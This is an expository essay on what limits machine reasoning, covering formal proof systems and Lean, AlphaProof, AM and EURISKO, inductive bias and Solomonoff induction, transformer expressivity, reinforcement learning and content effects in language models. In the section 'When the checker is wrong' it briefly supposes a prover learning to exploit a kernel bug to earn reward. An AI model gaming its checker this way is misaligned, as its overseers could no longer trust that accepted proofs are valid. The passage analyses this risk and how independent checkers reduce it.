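The statement "Peano arithmetic cannot prove this statement in fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If there were a proof that short, Peano arithmetic could also confirm by calculation that the proof exists, and so disprove the statement. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by going through all the shorter strings of symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof, but that takes at least a googolplex symbols. A system that can prove Peano arithmetic consistent can use the argument from consistency instead, which gives a proof of ordinary length.

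"A Curious Inference" (1987), by the American philosopher George Boolos, gives an example that doesn't refer to itself, a valid argument with five short premises about a fast-growing function. In first-order logic, any proof of its conclusion needs at least as many symbols as the number written as a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below it. In second-order logic, which can also make general claims about properties, a proof takes about a page.

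A first-order proof of Boolos's conclusion exists, but no machine could ever write it out. A prover confined to first-order logic would therefore fail to reach that conclusion, just as one confined to Peano arithmetic would fail to prove Goodstein's theorem, which has no proof in that system.

### Studying axioms without accepting them

A prover can still work out what follows from axioms that its formal system doesn't include. Lean cannot prove the continuum hypothesis, but it can prove "if the continuum hypothesis is true, then B" for any B that follows from it. Mathematicians often work this way. For example, number theorists have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

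Proofs can be coded as numbers and checked by arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic can prove that ZFC contains a proof of Goodstein's theorem. It can't get from there to the theorem itself, because its axioms don't establish that what ZFC proves about numbers is true. A prover limited to Peano arithmetic could therefore find every theorem of set theory, but it would have to present each one as a fact about what ZFC proves.

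People have used Lean to study systems quite unlike it. In 1937 Quine proposed an unusual set theory called New Foundations, and for decades nobody knew whether it was consistent. Reservoir's *New Foundations is consistent* describes a project that built a model of a related theory in Lean, which by an earlier theorem implies that New Foundations is consistent. Koenders (2020), in *Intuitionism in Lean*, formalised parts of Brouwer's mathematics, in which excluded middle is false, although most of Lean's library assumes it. Bresolin and Mamino note that Lean can also construct a model of ZFC with the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent.

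The choice of formal system limits what a prover can assert outright much more than what it can investigate, because it can still prove "if A, then B" when it can't prove A. Mathematicians who accept only ZFC are in the same position when they work on the continuum hypothesis. But the prover still needs some way to choose an A worth assuming, and Lean's rules don't help with that.

### Limits that come from libraries and problems

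Google DeepMind acknowledges that AlphaProof would not have been possible without the contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. If Mathlib lacks some concept, a prover has to build it from simpler ones before proving anything interesting about it. Lean's axioms allow this, but the search may take far longer than anyone will pay for.

LocalCharts' *The Age of Proofs is over*, a forum post written in response to AlphaProof, quotes the Russian mathematician Yuri Manin's view that the precision of mathematics lies first of all in its definitions, and that even rigorous proof is secondary. If he was right, AlphaProof has learned the less important part of mathematics. Its training rewards it for proving or disproving statements that come from human problems or are variations on them. The published description includes no reward for inventing useful definitions.

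A better library or a different reward could ease these limits without changing the axioms. These limits also explain more of current systems' failures than the axioms do. For example, AlphaProof missed two combinatorics problems that people solved without new axioms.

Some learned provers don't use a proof checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes an experimental OpenAI model that scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 Olympiad problems. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them. No formal system limited which steps it could write, but its proofs still had to persuade the graders, who might miss a subtle mistake or reject a valid argument because it was too strange to follow.

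### Proofs that people can check but not follow

Machines have been producing strange but valid arguments for decades. In the 1930s the American mathematician Herbert Robbins wondered whether three equations were enough to generate Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The third is

not (not (a or b) or not (a or not b)) = a

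Alfred Tarski and others worked on the question without success. In 1996, EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the three equations are enough after about eight days of computing. The proof was short, but it used long, ugly formulas and had no visible plan. Mathematicians later rewrote it to make it easier to follow.

In 2000 Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, found that a single equation is enough if we write everything in terms of one operation. Let a · b mean "not both a and b". The equation is

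((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c

Anyone can confirm that the equation is correct by trying all eight combinations of true and false. Showing that every other law of Boolean algebra follows from it is much harder, and Wolfram used an automated prover for this. He printed the proof in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) as two pages of lemmas in small type.

Both proofs use ordinary logic, although a reader without any background might think the machine was reasoning by a different one. Each step only replaces one expression with another that earlier lines have shown to be equal, as in school algebra. People can accept every inference and still be unable to explain why anyone would have thought of making it.

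### The mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026

Recent systems produce new mathematics on a far larger scale. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least ten years. According to Quartz (2026), Lean had checked every step of all ten proofs.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed, unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly every result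 came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

Some of these results would be extraordinary if correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a 1940s problem about operator algebras. Another claimed result is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

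Lean has checked only part of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version. On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, some to repair their proofs. Lean catches mistakes like a wrong sign, so the corrections are a good reason to treat the formalised results differently from the rest. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, and specialists have not had time to review most of them.

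The formalised proofs give better evidence about the machine's logic than the manuscripts that Lean hasn't checked. Because Lean accepted these proofs, people can follow each inference by rules they wrote themselves, even if the overall strategy is new. An unchecked manuscript could in principle rely on an unfamiliar rule of inference, but an ordinary mistake is far more likely, and the known corrections fixed ordinary mistakes. OpenAI, not the model, chose the questions.

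### When the checker is wrong

Everything so far assumes that Lean's kernel works as its designers intended. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 added features to make the kernel faster, but these introduced some bugs, and his consistency proof no longer applies directly. He then wrote a second checker in Lean itself, which can check all of Mathlib. He also began to prove this checker correct, and found a bug in Lean 4's original kernel in the process.

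In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with help from AI, according to a post-mortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The conjecture states that if we start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in its kernel. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of it. Their release note (Lean, 2026) adds that an independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, though Kumar had found a different one in it.

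Training a neural network with a faulty checker would reward it for any proof that used the fault. The network could then learn to reason by a rule that nobody intended. This rule would depart from the designers' logic, but it would be useless, because the July bug allowed a proof of any statement. Running several independent checkers makes this less likely, since the same proof would have to exploit a fault in each of them.

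### When the statement is wrong

A correct checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Bresolin and Mamino write the twin prime conjecture in Lean in a form equivalent to this:

∀a ∃b ∀c ∀d: (c + 2) × (d + 2) ≠ a + b, and (c + 2) × (d + 2) ≠ a + b + 2

The statement doesn't use the word "prime". In English, it is that for every number a there is a number b such that neither a + b nor a + b + 2 is the product of two numbers greater than 1. If it is true, there are twin primes beyond any point we choose, since a can be as large as we like.

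Suppose a translator mistakenly writes b in both places where the formula has a + b. The new formula only requires some b for which neither b nor b + 2 is such a product, and b = 3 always works. Lean would accept a proof a few lines long, and someone who read only the theorem's name might announce that a machine had solved one of the oldest problems in number theory.

This mistake is easy to spot because the formula is short. Recent research often depends on long chains of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what a theorem means. Bresolin and Mamino's equivalence result assumes the usual translations of arithmetic into Lean and into set theory. No proof checker can confirm that a formula matches what a mathematician had in mind, because the checker has only the formula.

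### Whether any machine has proposed a new foundation

None of the results described here gives mathematics a new foundation. AlphaProof works within Lean, and OpenAI's model answered questions that people had asked in existing terms. Wolfram's equation probably comes closest, but it generates the same Boolean algebra as the older axioms. He found it by having a computer check short equations one by one and discard those that could not work, and he decided in advance what the computer should look for.

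A machine that generated new axioms would also need a reason to accept some of them. Gödel suggested in 1947 that we might accept a new axiom because of its consequences, for instance if it shortened many proofs and settled questions that the old axioms left open. A machine could apply at least part of this test by measuring how much an axiom shortens known proofs and by checking any new predictions about particular numbers through calculation.

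Training like AlphaProof's does not encourage a prover to propose new axioms. If a prover could add whatever axioms it liked, the quickest way to prove any statement would be to add that statement as an axiom. The trainers therefore have to forbid new axioms, and a network that came up with a good one would receive no reward for it. So the fact that no learned prover has proposed a new foundation is weak evidence that none could.

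## How network design, representation and training limit what can be learned

AlphaProof's training does not reward inventing definitions, but in 1976 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that mainly invented them. It started from simple ideas about sets and lists, arrived at numbers, arithmetic and primes, and then stopped finding much of interest. Lenat came to think that the obstacle was the programming language he had used to write AM's concepts; no axiom or rule of inference had held the program back. People who build neural networks set similar limits when they choose a network's design, its data and what its training rewards.

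### AM and EURISKO

For each concept, AM kept a short program in Lisp that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM made new concepts by altering these programs. For instance, it could replace "set" with "list" to get a test for lists of lists. Many heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided the changes. One heuristic was that if some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, the overlap is worth defining and studying.

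AM reached numbers by looking for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would be equal. It replaced every item with the letter T, so a list of three towns and a list of three colours both became T, T, T. Haase (1987) points out in *Discovery Systems* that Lenat, not AM, named these lists "Numbers", and that AM used the heuristic behind them only once. AM then picked out the numbers with exactly two factors, the primes. Restricting addition to primes led it to Goldbach's conjecture, an eighteenth-century claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

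Lenat at first thought that AM had stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics. He therefore wrote a second program, EURISKO, which treated heuristics as another subject to make discoveries about. For years, nearly every heuristic it produced was useless. In their 1984 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown used this failure to explain why AM had succeeded.

Their explanation was that Lisp suits mathematics. Many useful mathematical concepts have Lisp definitions only a line or two long, and a small change to a short definition often gives another useful concept. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to them mostly produced junk. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes AM as searching "small Lisp predicates" rather than mathematical concepts.

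Lisp had never suited heuristics. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, and some of these parts ran to more than a page of code. Lenat and his program, EURISKO, gradually divided them into many small labelled fields, such as one for what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO also defined a new kind of field for roughly every seven heuristics it found, so it helped improve its own notation. In 1981 and 1982 it designed fleets of imaginary spaceships that won a national war-game tournament.

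EURISKO was worse at changing its own control procedure. Lenat had stored the procedure as data that the program could edit, but the edits always introduced bugs. At one point, EURISKO produced a heuristic that recommended deleting all machine-made heuristics, and that heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

Better notation would not have removed every limit because, as Lenat notes, a program that tests its ideas on a simulation can only rediscover what went into it. If the simulation follows Newton's physics, the program may find Newton's laws but will not find Einstein's.

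Researchers disagreed about how much the choice of Lisp explains AM's discoveries. Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, considers the explanation correct but incomplete. AM's first definition of multiplication was one small change away from what it started with, so exhaustive search would have found it. Haase thinks defining numbers was the greater achievement, because AM could then search among concepts it could not express before. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, doubts that Lisp mattered at all, because AM rarely altered the code of its definitions. He thinks AM's operations for building concepts would have produced interesting mathematics in any notation. He mentions a program by Weimin Shen that rediscovered addition, multiplication and logarithms by brute force, without altering any internal code.

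Dietterich also complained that nobody had properly tested any of these explanations. Other researchers would have had trouble testing them later, because Lenat kept EURISKO's code private and said in recent decades that he had no copies. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding both programs in public archives in 2023. Lenat's explanation is plausible, but it is still mostly his own account of his program.

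### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to predict the next one. If each number is double the one before, the answer is 16. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and it gives 14 next. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. One learner may answer 16 and another 14 because their inductive biases differ.

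Every learner needs a bias. The American researcher David Wolpert published a precise form of this claim in 1996, the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from labelled examples. In a simple version, there are finitely many inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the correct labels of some of them. If every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, then every learning method has an average accuracy of one half on the inputs it hasn't seen.

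Three switches that control a lamp in some unknown way show why. The switches have eight settings, and the learner has seen what happens at six. The lamp may be on or off at each of the other two, which leaves four possibilities. If the learner predicts "on" for both, it gets two right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the remaining case:

(2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1

It is right about one setting out of two on average, and any other pair of predictions gives the same total.

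The no-free-lunch theorem treats all labellings as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that what we have seen tells us nothing about what we haven't. People often conclude from the theorem that no general-purpose learning method can exist, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) observes, but that conclusion depends on the same assumption. Almost all labellings have no pattern. If the labels are written as a string of 0s and 1s, a pattern would allow a computer program shorter than the string to produce it. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

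The problems people care about are not a random sample of these strings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share much of their structure and that the inductive biases of neural networks fit it well. If so, one learner could do well on most practical problems despite the theorem. It would still have a broad bias, such as a preference for simple patterns.

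### Solomonoff induction and the choice of language

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into an exact method. It uses a measure now called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string x, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x, where U is a universal machine, one that can simulate any other. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity because a very short program prints it.

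This seems to depend on which programming language U uses, since a string may have a short program in one language and a long program in another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

This is because an interpreter for V's language can be written in U's language, and c is the interpreter's length. U can run any program for V with the interpreter in front of it. The interpreter is the same whichever string x the program prints, so c doesn't depend on x. Switching to another universal language therefore lengthens the shortest description by at most a fixed amount.

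Solomonoff induction considers every program that might have produced the data so far. It gives a program n bits long the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards programs whose output does not match the data, then predicts the continuation with the greatest total weight among the remaining programs.

Suppose a program K bits long generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. In the modern version of the method, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. When the method makes a wrong prediction, programs with at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong symbol, and the method discards them. After j mistakes, at most 2⁻ʲ of the weight is left. The program that generates the sequence is never wrong, so its weight of 2⁻ᴷ always remains. The method therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is. Using a different universal language adds at most c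 to this limit.

This guarantee is probably the best mathematical support for the hope of a universal reasoner that doesn't depend on its designer's language. But c can be enormous. If it is a million bits, it hardly matters for a string of ten billion bits, but for a string of a hundred bits the guarantee puts no useful limit on the effect of the language. A designer could choose a universal language in which the shortest program for "2, 4, 8" goes on to print 14, and a learner using that language would predict 14. It would correct itself after seeing a 16, but its initial bias came from the language.

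No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require solving a version of the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Practical learners can at best approximate it, and the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

### How a bad choice of language can ruin an agent

The guarantee also covers only prediction. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable worlds by weight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad choice of language can do AIXI far more harm than a fixed number of mistakes.

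A "dogmatic prior" is a starting set of weights that makes AIXI stick to whatever behaviour the designer of the language picked. To stop the agent from ever pressing a button, for example, the designer chooses a universal language in which the shortest programs, which AIXI weights most heavily, describe worlds where pressing a button brings zero reward for ever. While doing nothing still earns a little, the agent expects pressing a button to be much worse, so it never presses one and never finds out that the buttons are harmless. Leike explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this works for any behaviour a program can specify, as long as its expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero.

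A predictor with the same language would recover, because it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent observes only the results of its own actions, so a false belief can stop it from collecting the evidence that would correct the belief.

Leike's thesis also describes a "Gödel prior" that keeps AIXItl from ever taking any action. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that relies on proofs about how well its possible policies would do.

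The results show that being universal doesn't protect an agent from a bad starting point. They don't show that a sensible designer would run into trouble, since nobody would choose these languages except to make a point. Leike also found a partial remedy called Thompson sampling. The agent picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. This makes it try the buttons eventually, and in the long run it does nearly as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. The remedy is only partial because, if one of the buttons really does bring permanent zero reward, the agent finds out by pressing it.

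A language-neutral reasoner is therefore more plausible if it passively receives a very long stream of data than if it has to decide which experiments to run or which problems to work on, as scientists and mathematicians do. Even in the second case, a dogmatic agent and a curious one would disagree about what the world is like, but they could still agree about every deductive inference.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

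Modern language models use a network design called the transformer. It processes all its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions. One run through the layers, called a pass, produces one new token.

In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a formula of first-order logic with the added word "most" can describe everything a log-precision transformer does in one pass when it sorts strings into "yes" and "no". "Log-precision" means that the number of digits in each of the network's internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. In the formula, "most" means "at least half", and "all", "some" and "most" refer to positions in the input.

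Take strings made of the letters a and b. Let a(i) mean that the letter at position i is an a, and let M i mean "for at least half of the positions i". Then the formula

(M i: a(i)) ∧ (M i: b(i))

is true exactly when the string contains as many a's as b's. Ordinary first-order logic has no formula for this.

The additional word is needed because attention can take averages. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), ordinary first-order logic is enough for transformers with hard attention, in which each position takes information from a single other position. It isn't enough for soft attention, which averages information from many positions and is used in working language models.

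Some easily stated tasks probably have no such formula. Imagine five cups in a row, with a ball under one of them, and a long list of shuffles of the cups. To find where the ball ends up, one can follow the shuffles in order, or combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take about ten rounds of pairing and a million take about twenty, but a transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is. Most computer scientists believe that no cleverer method would let a fixed number of layers handle lists of any length, though nobody has proved it. A transformer probably also cannot work out in a single pass whether an arbitrarily nested statement built from "and", "or" and "not" is true, given which of its simplest parts are true.

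Writing down intermediate steps removes much of this limit. A language model can write where the ball is after the first shuffle, read that back, write where it is after the second, and so on, and each step is easy. In a 2023 paper on chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps can grow as some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way. Adding blank tokens to the input helps less. It lets the network do more work in parallel, but what the network computes with a fixed number of layers can still be described in first-order logic with "most".

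These theorems limit how much a transformer can compute at each step, but they don't settle which logic it reasons by. A transformer could learn to follow Belnap's four-valued truth tables, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would still give a two-valued formula describing what it did.

The theorems also don't cover what a network will learn. A transformer can in principle determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but training rarely produces a solution that works for long strings. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin argued in 2024 that this is because changing any single digit changes the answer, and training steers transformers away from functions that sensitive. This inductive bias comes from the network's design and the way people train it, and probably nobody chose it deliberately.

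### Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Many developers then train it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. This makes models much better at such problems. The training may teach a model new ways of reasoning, or it may make the model use those it learned from text more reliably. If the second explanation is right, the reasoning of these models may stay close to what people have written.

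Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, the probability that it succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose there are only two problems. The base model solves one of them on 10 per cent of its tries and the other on 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90 per cent of tries and never solves the second. The average results would be:

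| Tries | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Someone who wants a single answer should use the trained model, although the base model can solve more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models, training methods and kinds of problem. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 tries at each problem. The base models could also already produce the trained models' chains of reasoning, so the researchers concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

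With enough tries, a model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and pass@k still counts this as a success. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted a try as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and reported in 2025 that the trained models kept their advantage under this measure.

Saying that the base model could "already" do something is also misleading if it would need an unrealistic number of tries. A language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero, so with unlimited tries, a base model would eventually write every proof of any length it can output, if only by luck. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a trillion to one in two, it seems unreasonable to deny that the model has gained an ability.

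Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many tries it had. The gains were largest on the tasks that the starting model had handled worst. The starting model had already learned from a stronger one by distillation, so the experiment didn't test what reinforcement learning can add to text prediction alone.

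More training doesn't help if the model never succeeds, because there is then nothing to reward. A curriculum can get round this by starting with easier problems or giving away part of the solution. Once the model can solve these, it can start to succeed at slightly harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

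Reinforcement learning can produce abilities that weren't there at the start, as it did when AlphaZero learned chess starting from random moves. But AlphaZero played against itself, so one side earned a reward in every game that wasn't drawn. Its opponent was also always about as good as it was, which gave it a natural curriculum. A base model facing a problem far beyond its ability has neither a regular reward nor such a curriculum. Yue and colleagues probably described the usual effect of the training methods they tested, and longer or better-ordered training can probably do more.

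A model could learn new ways of reasoning without learning a new logic. The checker that assigns rewards compares the model's answer with a known answer, or runs its program on test cases. A model that adopted rules of inference that gave different results from ordinary mathematics would lose reward whenever the difference affected an answer. This training can make a model's reasoning stranger, but it pushes the conclusions towards those its developers already count as correct.

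## What kind of reasoning trained systems have acquired

The simplest way to find out what kind of reasoning a trained system has acquired is to give it arguments and record which ones it accepts. Psychologists have tested people this way since the 1960s, and researchers have now given many of the same problems to language models. If a language model reasoned by a logic of its own, these tests ought to reveal it.

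### How people go wrong with cards and syllogisms

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle now called the selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The solver has to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether it is true that "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, since it lets consonants have even numbers too. Fewer than one person in ten chooses correctly, according to Abe, Ozeki and colleagues in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

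People do much better when the rule is about what someone must do. Suppose the rule is that anyone sitting in first class must have a first-class ticket. An inspector obviously needs to check the people in first class and the people with second-class tickets. This is the same logical problem, with the second-class ticket in place of the 7.

A second kind of mistake involves syllogisms, which here means arguments whose two premises use "all", "some" or "no". An example is "All trains have wheels. Some things with wheels run late. So some trains run late." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the late things with wheels might all be buses. Replacing "run late" with "are prams" gives an argument of the same form with the absurd conclusion that some trains are prams. People are much more likely to notice that this second argument is invalid. In a 1983 experiment,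 participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

Psychologists use the name "content effect" for any influence of a problem's subject matter on people's logical judgement.

### The first comparison with language models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same problems to people and to five language models, the newest a version of GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems because the models' training data might have included the old ones. They tested 625 people, and then another 360 who were offered a bonus for solving the selection task.

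Every model did better on syllogisms when logic and belief agreed, and so did the people. On the selection task, realistic rules were easier than arbitrary ones for people and for three of the models, but the advantage was marginal for the other two. Overall, people did no better on this task than they would have by picking two cards at random. Only the slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", nearly all the people and models did well, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy.

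The models resembled people in more than their average scores. On the syllogisms and the easy sentences, they tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer. On the selection task, their mistakes were less like people's. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, such as A and 4, whereas the models more often chose a card like K, which cannot break the rule whatever is behind it.

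Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the similarity. The models may have copied mistakes that people made in the training text, or they may have learned that believable statements are usually true, which helps with both predicting text and reasoning quickly. Under the second explanation, a learner could develop the same bias without ever seeing a human mistake. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

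### Content effects in newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten later models on syllogisms. One of them, Qwen3-14B, got these percentages right when it had to answer at once:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 97.3 | 60.9 |
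| **Invalid argument** | 90.8 | 97.1 |

Their measure of the content effect is the average advantage that the model gets when belief supports the right answer:

((97.3 − 60.9) + (97.1 − 90.8)) / 2 ≈ 21 percentage points

When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell to about 1 point and its overall accuracy rose from 87 to 97 per cent.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the networks' internal activity. They averaged a network's activity over the arguments it classified as valid, did the same for those it classified as invalid, and took the difference. The result was a direction they could add to the network's activity to push its answer towards "valid". They used the same method to find a direction for statements the network classified as true or false. The two directions were similar, and adding the "true" direction could change whether the network classified an argument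 as valid. The confusion between truth and validity is therefore part of how these networks compute their answers, not just how they word them.

A model that answers immediately is more likely to accept that a conclusion follows if the conclusion is true, but the same model mostly stops doing this when it has room to work through the steps. One could describe the immediate answers as following an odd logic, but people also do better on such problems when they take longer, and we don't usually describe that as switching to a different logic.

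Abe and colleagues gave nine open-weight models 160 selection tasks, half with rules about obligations and half with arbitrary rules about things like cards. These are some of the percentages of completely correct answers:

| Model | Obligations | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
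| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The first three models in the table, which developers trained to reason before answering, do far better than people on arbitrary rules, but they still do better on obligations than on arbitrary rules. Their training data may have included many discussions of Wason's puzzle, so the comparison with people is not entirely fair.

The researchers also tested whether the models, like people, tended to choose whatever the rule mentioned. If the rule about vowels ended "it does *not* have an even number on the other side", the right cards would be A and 4, so a person who simply picked the cards mentioned in the rule would now be correct. The effect was clear in a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. On obligation rules, it chose the card that could break the second half of the rule 55 per cent of the time when the rule didn't contain "not", and 95 per cent of the time when the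 second half did.

Wason devised another task, in which someone has to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples and hearing whether they fit. People tend to propose examples that they expect to fit, which makes a wrong guess hard to detect. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that, among language models given this task, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 60 per cent of the rules about the order of numbers and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B found 16 per cent. A prompt called Think-in-Opposites, similar to advice that helps people, raised these figures to 72 and 36 per cent.

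Small models still show strong content effects. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a research competition on 960 syllogisms that marked programs down if the believability of a conclusion swayed them. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that used a four-billion-parameter model, which reasoned poorly on its own. The entry did much better when the researchers had the model translate each argument into a formula and left the proof to an ordinary theorem prover. The combined program therefore took its rules of inference from logicians, and only its ability to read English came from training.

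All these tests predate the strongest models of autumn 2026. Better models and written reasoning have both reduced the mistakes so far, so newer models probably make fewer.

### "If", "must" and "might"

Logicians disagree about whether some arguments with "if", "must" and "might" are valid. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) tested 29 models on arguments with these words. On the uncontroversial arguments, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the best model scored 89.5 per cent without writing out its reasoning.

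Two of the findings concern the word "if". In textbook classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true, so "If the match is struck, it will light" implies "If the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light." Ordinary speakers reject this inference, and the models mostly rejected it too. The second finding concerns arguments like those Vann McGee used against modus ponens, with basketball teams in place of Reagan, Carter and Anderson. Classical logic counts these arguments as valid. People tend to reject them, but the models that did best elsewhere all accepted them when they had to answer immediately. Models accepted them less often when they wrote out the steps, though many of the best models still did so surprisingly often.

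The answers about "must" and "might" come closer to looking like a strange logic. Suppose a dog called Fido is either in the house or in the garden, and nobody knows which. Consider two arguments:

1. Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. It is not the case that he must be in the garden. So he is inside.
2. Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. He might not be in the garden. So he is inside.

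Neither conclusion seems to follow, since the premises are true and Fido could be in the garden. Many models classified the first argument as valid and the second as invalid. The same models also classified as valid the inference from "he might not be in the garden" to "it is not the case that he must be". Together, that inference and the first argument lead from the premises of the second argument to its conclusion.

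When the researchers put all three questions to leading models in a single conversation, the answers often changed with the order of the questions, which makes it hard to tell whether the models follow any logic at all. If the answers had stayed the same in any order, they could have been taken as evidence of an alien logic, because some logicians have developed systems in which valid steps do not always add up to a valid argument. Holliday and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. The first argument has the familiar shape "A or B; not B; so A", and the second doesn't, so the models may be extending a pattern that works for simple sentences to sentences where it fails.

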